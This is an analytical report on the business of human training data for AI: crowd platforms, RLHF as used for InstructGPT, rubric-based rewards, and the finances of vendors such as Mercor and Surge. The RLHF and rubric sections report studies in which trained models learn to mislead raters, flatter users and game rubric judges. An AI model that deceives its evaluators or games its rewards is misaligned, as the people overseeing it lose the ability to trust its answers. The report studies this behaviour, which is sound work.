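Neglect by a giant parent company can't explain what happened to Appen, the Australian firm that had bought CrowdFlower's successor. Data work was Appen's whole business. It had its own crowd of more than a million contractors, many of them working for a handful of large American technology companies. Its annual results show a steep fall all the same:

| Year | Appen's revenue (US$ million) |
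|---|---|
| 2021 | 447 |
| 2022 | 388 |
| 2023 | 273 |
| 2024 | 234 |

Appen's revenue had already fallen by 39% in the two years before Google ended its contract in March 2024, which people often blame for the decline. The fall also began before customers could use ChatGPT as an alternative. Google's work had been worth about $83 million to Appen in 2023. Appen's other customers spent about $190 million that year and at least $216 million in 2024, a rise of about 14%, even if Google kept buying at its old rate until its contract ended. Orders for generative AI projects and growth in China contributed to the increase. The recovery was fragile, though. Total revenue in the first half of 2025 was about $102 million, some 10% less than a year earlier, although part of that drop came from the end of the remaining Google work.

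Appen's troubles therefore suggest that demand for general crowd work weakened across the industry, and that good management wasn't enough to protect a company that depended on it. Appen also relied heavily on a few customers, and one customer's decision removed 30% of its 2023 revenue. An outsider looking only at Appen's total revenue could easily have mistaken that loss for a collapse in demand for human data, even though AI developers were rapidly increasing their spending with specialist vendors at the time.

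### What the surviving platforms sell

Several platforms that began with a general crowd of workers are still open, but most have changed what they offer. Toloka, which the Russian technology company Yandex launched in 2014 as a marketplace much like Mechanical Turk, now sells AI developers the work of screened experts as well as that of its crowd. Jeff Bezos's investment firm led a $72 million investment in Toloka in May 2025, fifteen months before Amazon, which he founded, announced the end of Mechanical Turk. Clickworker, a German platform that opened in the same year as Mechanical Turk, joined the Canadian data company LXT in late 2024. It sells surveys and simple tasks, as well as voice recordings, photographs and videos that its members make of themselves and their surroundings. Customers can ask, for example, for speakers of a certain dialect or people in a certain age group.

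Prolific has stayed closest to the original idea, since its customers still post short tasks to a large pool of ordinary people. Sehgal and colleagues report about 102,000 active members in the United States, 54,000 in Britain and 13,000 in Canada. Customers are largely paying to reach the right respondents. A political scientist studying British pensioners' views on a tax needs answers from the pensioners themselves, even if a chatbot could write more polished ones.

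Much of the work researchers now want from crowds involves AI. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed researchers, 100 of whom had run crowd studies. Of these, 58% had used crowds to evaluate model output, 38% had used them to train models, and 35% had run behavioural or cognitive studies. Prolific was the most widely used platform, at 53%, while 47% had used Mechanical Turk. The respondents chose to take part and more than half worked in Europe, so these percentages may not hold for researchers in general. They do suggest that many researchers had used Mechanical Turk and still had reasons to use a crowd platform when it closed.

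General crowd work has therefore outlived its best-known marketplace, mostly on platforms that know more about their workers than Amazon did. But on Prolific, as on Mechanical Turk, an approval rate is very weak evidence that a person did the work. In the records that Sehgal and colleagues examined, researchers approved 99.6% of the submissions that ChatGPT had helped with, almost exactly the same share as for the rest. They approved all 60 of the assisted submissions for which the instructions had clearly forbidden AI. Prolific's optional AI detector checks only open-ended questions, while about half of the assisted submissions involved ratings, multiple-choice questions or other fixed answers.

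## Why did the money move to specialists?

While Mechanical Turk and Appen were losing customers, AI developers were spending more each year on human data, much of it from programmers, lawyers and doctors. They turned to specialists mainly because chatbots became good enough that ordinary raters often couldn't tell a right answer from a wrong one, and because developers then found that they could train on rubrics, which they hired professionals to write. Both changes follow from how RLHF works.

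### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, a pretrained model with 175 billion weights, into InstructGPT. Roughly 40 contractors first wrote demonstrations, answering about 13,000 prompts (requests that people type in) as they thought a good assistant should. Some prompts came from OpenAI's customers, but for the earliest models the contractors had to invent them, because few people were sending GPT-3 instructions. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 to predict the contractors' answers word by word.

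Next, for each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons (9 × 8 ÷ 2), far more data than showing someone two answers at a time. OpenAI used the rankings to train the reward model, a model with 6 billion weights that scores answers in RLHF. If answers A and B score r_A and r_B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

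Suppose the reward model scores A at 0.5 and B at 1.5, but the contractor preferred A. The formula gave that preference a 27% chance. Training measures the error as the negative natural logarithm of this chance, here 1.31, and adjusts the weights to raise A's score and lower B's. If the two scores swap, the predicted chance rises to 73% and the error falls to 0.31. Training repeats this over all the pairs to minimize the average error.

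A reward model can't predict people's choices perfectly, because people disagree. Any two of OpenAI's contractors picked the same answer about 73% of the time on average. In a separate test, reward models correctly predicted 72% of the choices made by contractors whose rankings they had trained on and 70% of those made by other contractors, so the models had evidently learned something more general than a few people's tastes.

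The last stage used 31,000 more prompts and no human labels at all. The chatbot wrote an answer, the reward model scored it, and training made high-scoring answers more probable. If nothing held it back, the chatbot would drift towards any odd text that happened to get a high score, so OpenAI subtracted a penalty. Training maximised

r − β × ln(p_new / p_old)

where p_new is the probability that the chatbot now gives this answer, p_old is the probability that the model trained only on demonstrations would have given it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If an answer becomes ten times as probable as before, the penalty is 2.3β, so the chatbot moves a long way from the demonstrations only where the gain in score is large.

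The contractors preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to answers from GPT-3, which was more than 100 times bigger. When the two models were the same size, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text, InstructGPT invented information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%). Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on two large public collections of language tasks, and the contractors preferred InstructGPT to these versions 78% and 79% of the time. Paying 40 people had improved OpenAI's model more than using free data or making it 100 times bigger. Most of the judges had also supplied the training data, but a separate group who had supplied none had similar preferences.

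### When raters can't see the mistake

RLHF trains a model to produce answers that raters approve of, which are the same as good answers only if the raters can tell which answers are good. *Feeding the machine*, a 2025 feature in The Verge, calls people's preferences a crude signal. A model can learn to praise the user much more easily than to check facts against reliable sources.

Sometimes raters lack the background to label data correctly. In 2022 the data vendor Surge relabelled a Google dataset that sorted Reddit posts by emotion, and found 30% of the labels severely wrong, according to the investment researchers at Contrary Research. Google had used workers in India, who labelled posts like "Yay, cold McDonald's. My favorite" as love. Surge sells a more expensive alternative, so it had an incentive to find mistakes, but this mistake is hard to dispute. The raters lacked familiarity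 with American sarcasm, a kind of expertise that doesn't come from a degree.

Harder material defeats well-qualified raters too. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people judge a model's answers before and after RLHF. For the reading task, 35 people, many of them teachers, writers and editors, had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct, with the model arguing for one of them. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on tests of their own. The researchers already knew the right answers, so they could count the raters' errors:

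| Task | Raters wrong before RLHF | Raters wrong after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, rewards based on ratings of similar arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, rewards based on general chatbot preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% |

RLHF barely changed how often the model was right, but it increased the share of answers that raters approved by 6 to 14 percentage points. Among reading questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the raters in the first row accepted 41% of the wrong answers before RLHF and 65% afterwards. Random guessing between the two options would have led them to accept about 50%. The trained model had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence. On the programming task, it wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests that raters tended to try.

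These models were small, and the time limits were tight. For programming, the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests instead of training a reward model on people's choices, because they had noticed that their raters wrote only two or three simple tests each. The raters had good reason to be careful, since they could earn up to $3 for a correct reading judgment and $9 for a correct programming one. The answer key for the reading task came from people with no time limit, so extra time would probably have helped as much as extra qualifications.

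The usual remedy in crowd work, adding more raters, becomes very expensive here. Suppose each rater judges a program correctly 54.3% of the time, as these students did after RLHF, and errs independently of the others. A majority vote would need about 220 raters to be right 90% of the time. At ten minutes each and $25 an hour, judging one program would cost roughly $900. On the reading task in the first row, if every rater had the same 58.5% chance of being wrong, adding raters would make the majority wrong more often.

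Much professional work also takes longer than ten minutes to check. A rater will notice that a merger memo has missed a clause requiring a lender's consent only if they read the loan agreements and know that such clauses exist. Developers at first responded by hiring people with the right background to rate answers and write examples. In early 2024 Scale AI asked Mercor, then a small recruiting firm, for 1,200 software engineers. But *Feeding the machine* says that using expert raters often led to models that sounded more expert but still gave answers too unreliable to use.

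A computer can check a program by running it, but other professions had no such test. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"; 科技迷M, 2026) describes AI developers deciding to create a similar check for work like financial analysis or advertising copy. They paid professionals to write down, in detail, what counts as doing the job well.

### How a specialist writes a rubric

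*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the process in unusual detail. The paper tests AI systems that search the web and write long reports, and three people prepared each task. One wrote a prompt and a list of criteria. Another criticised the draft and sent it back until both were satisfied. A third, who had not been involved, reviewed the result and made final changes. Each criterion got a weight from −5 to +5. Weights of 4 or 5 marked things an acceptable answer must contain, and weights of −4 or −5 marked errors that could make an answer useless or harmful.

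The finished set had 2,593 criteria for 101 prompts and took more than 2,800 hours of human work. That is about 28 hours per prompt, or a little over an hour per criterion, although the total includes work besides writing the criteria. *Feeding the machine* reports that data workers often spend ten hours or more on one rubric. *PRBench* (2025), a test in finance and law, has over 19,000 criteria for 1,100 tasks.

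Most of the effort goes into making each criterion something a reader can check. Two people may disagree, for example, about whether an answer "discusses the risks." Sharma and colleagues found that adding a few short examples to each criterion raised agreement between model judges and people by 1 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. When they had a language model expand the criteria instead, agreement fell by about 20 points. The people who wrote the original criteria had strong science or engineering backgrounds and chose topics they knew, but not all were specialists in the subject, so careful writing seems to matter as well as professional knowledge.

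Work on rubrics is now divided into several jobs. Of the data workers 科技迷M interviewed, some write rubrics, some grade other people's rubrics, some use them to judge chatbot answers, and some write the ideal answer that a rubric describes. Some also write out the reasoning behind the ideal answer, in the style of a chatbot thinking aloud.

### From a list to a training signal

Suppose a patient asks, "I take warfarin and my back hurts. Can I take ibuprofen?" Warfarin prevents blood clots, and ibuprofen can make bleeding more likely. A doctor writes this rubric:

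| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Warns that taking ibuprofen with warfarin can cause serious bleeding | +5 |
| Advises asking a doctor or pharmacist before taking a painkiller | +3 |
| Mentions paracetamol as the usual alternative | +2 |
| Suggests skipping warfarin for a few days | −4 |

The chatbot's answer warns about bleeding and mentions paracetamol. It doesn't mention a doctor or pharmacist and suggests skipping the warfarin. It scores 5 + 2 − 4 = 3 points out of a possible 10.

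A model marks the answers. In *Autorubric*, a marking software package by Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), the judge model checks the answer against each criterion separately and gives a reason for each decision. The software adds up the weights of the criteria met, divides by the total of the positive weights, and treats any result below zero as zero. The judge often makes mistakes. On chemistry exam answers that people had already marked, its decisions matched theirs 78% of the time, or 81% after seeing five marked examples.

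How the points are added up also matters. Some researchers give an answer points for each penalty it avoids, then divide its score by the total of the weights. Under that rule, the warfarin answer gets 7 out of 14, and a blank page gets 4 out of 14 because it gives no dangerous advice.

To train on the rubric, a developer has the chatbot answer the same prompt several times and compares the scores. Here are four possible answers, with an average score of 0.5:

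| Answer | Score | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|
| Meets all three positive criteria | 1.0 | +0.5 |
| Gives only the bleeding warning | 0.5 | 0 |
| Warns, mentions paracetamol, suggests skipping warfarin | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Only mentions paracetamol | 0.2 | −0.3 |

Training makes the words of the best answer more probable and those of the bottom two less probable. The standard method, GRPO, also divides each score's difference from the group average by the spread of the scores. Because training compares each answer only with the others in its group, it can reinforce a bad answer. If the other three had all scored 0.2, training would have reinforced the answer that told a patient to skip warfarin.

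### What training on rubrics achieved

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion weights on about 20,000 medical questions, scoring 16 answers to each. Their main test was HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics that physicians wrote for OpenAI. The best version scored up to 31% higher than a model trained with a judge that simply marked each answer from 1 to 10. This gain is relative, so a rise from 20% to 26% would count as 30%.

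They then ran a more revealing comparison. They trained on about 3,500 of the HealthBench conversations, kept 1,000 for testing, and varied what the model learned from:

| What the model learned from | Test score |
|---|---|
| Imitating experts' answers | 20.4% |
| A judge's mark from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| A judge's mark after seeing a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
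| Rubrics that people wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Demonstrations scored lowest, which helps explain why developers wanted experts to write criteria as well as answers. But rubrics written by people did no better than those a model wrote from a good answer. The doctor's knowledge clearly helped, and it seems to have helped just as much when a model turned it into a rubric. The test probably overstates the benefit of all the rubric methods, because HealthBench scores answers with rubrics and the same model graded answers in both training and testing.

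Failures appear when someone reads the answers without the rubric, the list of criteria used to grade them. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained similar models on medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong judge to grade the answers. A panel of three leading models then checked the judges' decisions. On medical questions, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the credit the models had newly gained from the weak judge early in training, and 65% by the end. With the strong judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. The weak judge had typically given credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion, assumed that the answer implied something it didn't state, or accepted a wrong claim because it was on the right topic.

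Training the model with the strong judge didn't fix the larger problem. When the panel had the rubric, it preferred the trained model's medical answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by about 1 point but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.1 and conciseness by 2.9.

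Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is what rubrics usually contain. About 90% of the weight in their rubrics rewarded an answer for including something, and under 9% depended on whether the answer was true or avoided something undesirable. A doctor can list the facts that belong in an answer about warfarin, but not every way the answer could be wrong, vague or tedious. An answer could score 10 out of 10 on the rubric above while recommending a dangerous dose of paracetamol, because the rubric has no line about doses.

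No doctor judged the answers in this experiment, and software generated the training rubrics. The physicians' rubrics in HealthBench were less lopsided, with about 76% of the weight on what an answer should include, so professionals may be better at anticipating mistakes. All three rubric studies, by Sharma, Gunjal and Mahmoud, came largely from Scale AI, which sells this kind of data, so the gains they report deserve a little suspicion and the failures they report are more persuasive.

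Researchers have tried several fixes. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) addresses answers that miss a vital criterion but make up the points on easier ones. In the warfarin example, an answer with no bleeding warning can still score 5 out of 10, the same as an answer that gives only the warning. One way to prevent this is to group criteria so that an answer earns nothing unless it meets all of them. *OPD Before RL* (2026) instructs the judge to refuse credit when an answer copies the wording of a criterion, declares itself comprehensive, or promises content it doesn't provide. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out criteria at random during training, so the model has a less predictable list to exploit.

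None of these methods can supply a penalty that nobody has thought of. The obvious solution is for a specialist to read the trained model's answers, find the new mistakes and add penalties for them to the rubric. Rubric failures may therefore create more work for rubric writers, at least until models can find the mistakes themselves.

Developers can also combine rubrics with comparisons. In *LegalRewardBench* (2026), people with legal knowledge wrote rubrics, and a model used them to score answers to open-ended questions. The researchers selected pairs with a clear difference in score, had a person judge which answer was better, and kept only the pairs on which the person and the scores agreed. The attorneys whom Yang and colleagues tested were much better at comparing legal work than at scoring it with rubrics, which might favor asking for comparisons directly. But the better answers in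 that study were usually longer, and about two-thirds of the attorneys' advantage over chance was associated with length, so lawyers in a hurry may simply prefer the longer answer.

### What a training signal costs

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) puts the cost of a simple comparison at between $0.10 and $0.70. Harder comparisons cost more because people have to read more. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), choosing between two long answers to a difficult question took 419 seconds, which is $5.82 at $50 an hour. The attorneys in Yang and colleagues' study took a median of 1.9 minutes per comparison, or about $4 at $125 an hour, the rate the researchers used for most of them.

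A rubric that takes ten hours at $150 an hour costs $1,500, which looks absurd beside a 70-cent label. But the specialist is paid once, and the rubric can score any number of answers to its prompt:

| Answers scored | Rubric cost per answer |
|---|---|
| 80 | $18.75 |
| 1,000 | $1.50 |
| 10,000 | $0.15 |
| 100,000 | $0.015 |

The judge model adds little to the cost. Rao and Callison-Burch spent about $12 on judging for a small training run of 50 steps. Excluding judging, the rubric becomes cheaper per answer than the $5.82 comparison after 258 answers, and cheaper than the 70-cent label after 2,143.

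Research experiments score fewer answers than that. With 16 answers per prompt and five passes through the data, a rubric scores only 80. But those scores also rank the answers within each group, and 16 answers form 120 pairs. Five groups give 600 pairs at $2.50 each, or somewhat more after allowing for ties. On that basis, the expensive hour already costs less per pair than the hard comparison, but more than the cheap one. Companies don't publish how many attempts they score. If an attempt costs a dollar of computing, the $2,400 per task that Barber and Denain quoted would pay for 2,400 attempts, and the rubric would cost about 63 cents per attempt.

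This arithmetic leaves out that a reward model trained on comparisons can score unlimited answers, including answers to prompts that no person has seen, as InstructGPT's did. Raters can also produce more data per hour. When the people in the text-span study also marked the passages they disliked, they took 9% longer and produced about ten training pairs instead of one, at roughly 61 cents each. Comparisons remain a bargain if raters can recognise good answers, but rubrics are worth the money on tasks where they can't, because a model learns very little from cheap labels that are wrong almost half the time.

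A rubric normally serves only one prompt, so developers need many. People in the data industry told The Verge that AI companies order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for a single training run. At ten hours each, 100,000 rubrics would take a million hours and cost $150 million at $150 an hour, before the vendor's margin. Vendors can reduce the bill by allowing less time per task. One retail specialist told 科技迷M that her limit for each task had fallen from eight hours to five and then to three and a half, by which point she was switching off the monitoring software and asking ChatGPT for help.

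## How large is the specialist data business, and how secure is its income?

Orders from AI developers have made a few data vendors very large very quickly. Three college students started Mercor in January 2023 to find Indian programmers for American start-ups. According to Contrary Research, the first customer paid $500 a week for a programmer, and Mercor kept roughly 30%. In November 2026 investors put $750 million into the company at a valuation of $20 billion. Mercor now mostly supplies lawyers, doctors, bankers and engineers to AI developers, and keeps about a third of what the developers pay.

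### What the vendors sell in a year

The large specialist vendors are private companies, so the available figures come from their own statements, leaks to journalists, and estimates by research firms such as Sacra. Some are revenue earned over a year and some are run rates (a recent month multiplied by twelve), and their dates differ by up to two years:

| Vendor | Latest reported sales | Kind of figure | Latest reported valuation |
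|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $2 billion, June 2026 | Run rate | $20 billion, November 2026 |
| Surge AI | $1.4 billion, 2025 | Year's revenue | $15–30 billion, in talks during 2025 |
| Handshake (AI training only) | Nearly $1 billion, April 2026 | Run rate | About $3.5 billion, January 2022 |
| Scale AI | $870 million, 2024 | Year's revenue | About $29 billion, June 2025 |
| Turing | About $300 million, early 2025 | Run rate | $2.2 billion, March 2025 |
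| micro1 | $100 million, December 2025 | Run rate | $500 million, September 2025 |

Surge's revenue is the hardest of these to establish. Edwin Chen, a former Google and Meta engineer, founded the company in 2020 and built it without outside investors. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that it was already profitable when it first sought outside investment in July 2025. Contrary Research says Surge passed $1.2 billion in revenue in 2024, but Sacra's *Surge AI* describes the same figure as annualised revenue, which could be well above what the company earned that year. Reuters' sources said only that 2024 revenue was above $1 billion, according to OODAloop's *Scale AI’s Bigger Rival Surge AI Seeks Up to $1 Billion*. The $1.4 billion figure for 2025 comes from Moreau (2026), in *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI*, and is even less certain. If it's right, Surge grew modestly in a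 year when some of its rivals grew many times over. The run rate of micro1, for example, rose from $7 million to $100 million during 2025.

The figures in the table add up to a little under $6 billion a year, not counting Snorkel AI, which sells labelling software as well as data, or the companies that record data for robots. This total is crude because Scale's figure dates from before it lost some of its biggest customers, and several of the others are probably too low by now. Sacra's *Mercor* estimates that Mercor alone had reached a run rate of $3 billion by the end of October 2026. A reasonable guess for the whole group is $5 billion to $8 billion.

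Chinese vendors are much smaller, but investors are just as optimistic about them. The Information's *Why China’s Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation* reported in September 2026 that one vendor had reached a $1 billion valuation with $30 million in orders. Orders are promises to buy, so the revenue it had earned may have been lower. Mercor also wants Chinese model developers as customers and plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

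### Before and after contractor pay

When a developer pays a vendor $150 for an hour of a lawyer's time, the vendor counts all $150 as revenue, even though about $100 of it goes to the lawyer. Sacra's *Handshake vs Mercor* likens this to an online marketplace reporting the full price of everything its sellers sold. People in the industry call the full amount gross revenue and what remains after contractors' pay net revenue.

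Handshake began as a job site for students and graduates, where employers pay for access to candidates. In January 2025 it started a second business, recruiting some of those graduates, especially people with doctorates, to make training data. According to The Information, the run rate of this second business rose from $5–10 million in spring 2025 to $550 million in January 2026 and nearly $1 billion in April.

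After paying contractors, Handshake keeps about $300 million of that billion. Its recruiting business brings in about $150 million a year, according to a summary of the same report in Augment's *Handshake*. Recruiting is therefore only about 13% of gross revenue but a third of net revenue. Sacra's *Handshake* puts the gross margin (the share of revenue left after direct costs) at about 80% for the job site and 30% for AI training.

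Together, the two adjustments shrink Mercor's 2025 figure by a factor of almost eight. Sacra estimates that the company ended the year with a run rate of $760 million, but it had earned only about $360 million over the year because most of its growth came late. Its gross margin was about 27%, which left roughly $100 million in gross profit.

### Do Mercor's figures add up?

More is known about Mercor's finances than about its competitors', because The Information obtained some of the company's financial documents in July 2026. Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of that, or $559 million, came from companies that build AI models. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, and its gross margin had risen to 33% by the second quarter, according to a Chinese account of The Information's report, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*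 ("The AI 'data factory' behind OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly took 4.16 billion yuan in half a year, more than in all of last year") by 茄子 (2026).

Mercor also advertises how much it pays out each day, which allows a rough check on its revenue. If contractors receive two-thirds, revenue should be one and a half times their pay:

| Source | Paid to contractors per day | Per year | Implied gross run rate |
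|---|---|---|---|
| Company blog, May 2026 | $2 million | $730 million | $1.1 billion |
| Job adverts still online in July 2026 | $3 million | $1.1 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Company website, July 2026 | $4 million | $1.46 billion | $2.2 billion |

The first row comes from *When you go from $2 million a month* (Brazeal and Shimozawa, 2026). The paper equates $2 million a day with $14 million a week, so it makes sense to multiply the daily figure by 365 rather than by the number of working days. It also says the run rate had passed $1 billion earlier in the year, which fits. The last row, from Mercor, fits the company's statement that its run rate passed $2 billion in June. The adverts in the middle row are probably out of date.

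The half-year total supports this timing. A run rate of $2 billion means June brought in about $167 million. That leaves $447 million for January to May, an average of $89 million a month, or a run rate of about $1.1 billion. June's sales were therefore nearly double the earlier monthly average. Either demand rose very sharply in early summer or June was an unusually good month, and the run rate alone doesn't show which.

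All of these numbers ultimately come from Mercor, so comparing them could reveal a careless exaggeration but not a consistent one. Still, the payouts on a public website match the revenue in documents that journalists saw separately, and the growth seems to have continued. Mercor told investors it expected a run rate of $2.8 billion at the end of 2026, and Sacra's October estimate is already higher. Even if sales had stopped growing in June, Mercor would have brought in another $1 billion in the second half, for a total of about $1.6 billion in 2026.

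Mercor has to pay more than 400 employees and a large bill for AI models out of the third of revenue it keeps. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) that Mercor spends three times as much on running models as on employees' salaries. The company made $6 million in profit in the first half of 2025 and was reportedly bringing in more cash than it spent in early 2026, according to Sacra.

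The $20 billion valuation is therefore ten times Mercor's run rate in June, but thirty times the part of it that Mercor keeps. The company also didn't receive all of the $750 million. Some of it went to employees who were selling shares, and Mercor hasn't disclosed how much (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*).

Investors paying that much presumably expect the margin to widen. Mercor itself forecasts 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. If a contractor earns $95 an hour, roughly the average that Mercor advertises, the customer pays $142 at a 33% margin. To reach 56% on the same work, Mercor would have to charge $216, or keep the price at $142 and cut the contractor's pay to $62. Neither looks easy, because customers and contractors can both go to Surge or Handshake.

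The other way is to sell products that don't need new labour for each sale. Mercor already offers ready-made datasets, which it can sell to several customers after paying for the work once. In July 2026 it bought Deeptune, a New York start-up whose team had spent two years building copies of hundreds of business applications for AI systems to practise on. Mercor can reuse these copies. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, notes that Foody had personally invested in Deeptune before his company bought it, which raises a question about a conflict of interest. The purchase still makes commercial sense, because some researchers think practice in simulated software could replace part of the human feedback that Mercor sells.

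If Mercor's share of its revenue reaches 56%, its contractors will get 44% instead of 67%. Revenue could then grow by half without any increase in their total pay. As vendors sell more software, their sales will become a worse guide to the amount of human work.

### How much do developers spend?

Barber and Denain cite a figure for what Anthropic might spend on training environments. It is the best-documented figure similar to the common claim that each leading AI developer spends $1 billion a year on human data. But it was one company's plan and included software, so it is little help in estimating what OpenAI or Google was paying people to write and judge answers.

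The vendors' sales suggest that the figure was too high when people began repeating it but may be about right now. Sacra estimates that Surge earned its roughly $1.2 billion in 2024 from about 12 customers, an average of $100 million each. By June 2026, model developers were buying from Mercor at a rate of about $1.8 billion a year. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind accounted for most of that, each was spending something like $500 million a year with Mercor alone. Spending with Surge, Handshake and other vendors could easily bring the largest buyers' totals to $1 billion. But how these three divide their orders is a guess, and the total excludes what developers pay people they employ directly.

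Even at $1 billion, human data is cheap compared with computing. Barber and Denain cite a projection of $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing, roughly three times the combined sales of all the vendors in the table. Doubling the price of data would add about 5% to the combined bill for data and computing, so a developer has little reason to haggle over a lawyer's hourly rate if her work makes the computing more productive. Vendors are therefore unlikely to lose these customers over price. They are more likely to lose them because the data stops improving the models, a rival's data is better, or the customer no longer trusts them.

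### Customers who can leave

Scale AI lost two major customers, OpenAI and Google, after their competitor Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the company in June 2025. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to run Meta's new superintelligence lab. An order for training data reveals what a developer thinks its models do badly and how it plans to improve them, and neither OpenAI nor Google wanted a rival to own nearly half of the firm that handled those orders.

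Mercor and Surge quickly picked up much of the work, according to Contrary Research. Mercor's run rate rose from $75 million in February 2025 to $450 million in October. OpenAI and Google still wanted people to make data for them, and bought it from other vendors. The vendor they left lost business while spending across the industry kept rising, as had happened when Appen lost Google in 2024.

Easy switching helps whichever vendor is growing, but it gives every vendor reason to worry. Handshake went from almost nothing to a run rate of nearly $1 billion in about a year, which is very good evidence both of demand and that an established vendor can't keep competitors out. Handshake could recruit quickly because it already had a large network of graduates and good relations with their universities. Mercor's advantages are its screening system, in which an AI interviewer questions applicants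 for 20 minutes, and its records of how well people have worked. These probably help, but they evidently didn't stop Handshake. Scale tried to protect its position by suing Mercor in September 2025, alleging that a former employee had downloaded confidential documents about Scale's customers before joining Mercor, but it later dropped the case.

Developers could also do the vendors' work themselves. A company that spends $500 million a year with Mercor pays about $165 million more than the contractors receive. Mercor serves all its customers with just over 400 employees, so a large developer could probably hire its own recruiters and reviewers with that $165 million. Sacra reports that OpenAI has been building its own network of experts, and so has LinkedIn, which has more professionals on its site than any data vendor. Software from companies such as Labelbox lets a developer organise the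 work without a vendor.

Developers still have good reasons to use vendors. Mercor can put more than 5,000 contractors on a single project, and the developer doesn't have to find them other work when it ends. The vendor also carries the legal risk. In a proposed class action in California, workers accuse Surge of misclassifying them as independent contractors, and a developer that hired them directly could face the same claim. Sacra adds that banks and law firms are unlikely to share their working methods with an AI company that might automate their business, so developers need a way to reach people who used to work there. This is a weaker argument for vendors, because a developer can hire a former banker as easily as Mercor can.

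When a customer cuts its spending, contractors bear most of the loss. If a developer cancels $300 million of orders at Mercor, contractors lose about $200 million, because Mercor has no obligation to keep paying them, and Mercor loses about $100 million. Vendors are therefore sturdier than having so few customers would suggest, since contractor pay, their largest cost, falls when orders do.

### The March 2026 breach

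Mercor lost work from a major customer, Meta, after a security breach. In March 2026 attackers reached Mercor's systems through LiteLLM, widely used free software that connects programs to AI models. Hackers claimed to have taken four terabytes of data. Meta stopped all work with Mercor while it investigated, and five contractors sued over the alleged exposure of their personal information. Meta still hadn't resumed work in late July, according to 茄子.

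A data vendor is an attractive target because of the information it holds. Before starting work, Mercor's contractors record a video interview, prove their identity, pass a background check and fill in tax forms, so the company has sensitive records on a very large number of people. It may also hold material from its customers' secret projects. Mercor engineers Brazeal and Shimozawa acknowledge that the company's processes and data systems hadn't kept up as payments rose from $200,000 to more than $14 million a week. Sacra cites reports in Forbes of employees manipulating bonus payments and of suspected North Korean workers getting onto the platform under false identities. Mercor says it recovered the money and that customers lost nothing.

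Yet Mercor's run rate roughly doubled in the months after the breach. Meta's share of Mercor's sales isn't public, so Meta may have been a fairly small customer. More probably, other developers were increasing their orders so fast that Mercor could replace a large one. Either way, the episode was only a mild test of how secure Mercor's income is, because losing a customer is far easier while the others are spending more every month than after their spending has stopped growing. A breach that worried OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at the same time could have put Mercor out of business.

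### Can Mercor find other customers?

Mercor has told investors that AI start-ups and large companies in other industries will bring in more revenue than model developers by 2028, and that the developers' share will fall below a third by 2030. Mercor made this forecast while raising money, so it had an incentive to play down its dependence on model developers, which investors were likely to ask about.

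Spending by customers other than model developers would have to grow many times over to supply two-thirds of Mercor's revenue, as the company forecasts. At the run rate of June 2026, model developers were spending about $1.8 billion a year, still 91% of the total, and everyone else about $180 million. If developers' spending never grew again, other customers would have to spend over $3.6 billion a year, about twenty times what they spend now. If developers doubled their orders, other customers would have to spend about forty times as much as now. Mercor could also meet its forecast if developers cut their orders. If those fell to $400 million, other customers would need to spend only a little over $800 million, but Mercor's total revenue would be lower than it is today.

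There is some evidence of interest from other buyers. Mercor's material for investors lists the financial companies Ramp, Blue Owl and Citi as customers. The plan is for a company to take an open model, which anyone can download and modify, and train it for its own work instead of paying for a leading developer's model. Mercor would first build a test from the company's real tasks, then supply data and training environments to improve the model where it fails. Jai Das of Sapphire Ventures told Riley that he expects demand to move this way as open models improve. His firm invested in Mercor in November, so it would benefit. Another investor, Nvidia, is also a customer. It uses Mercor's data to develop its own open models, according to The Information's *Nvidia Discusses Funding Its AI Data Supplier Mercor*. Nvidia also sells the chips that companies would use to train and run open models.

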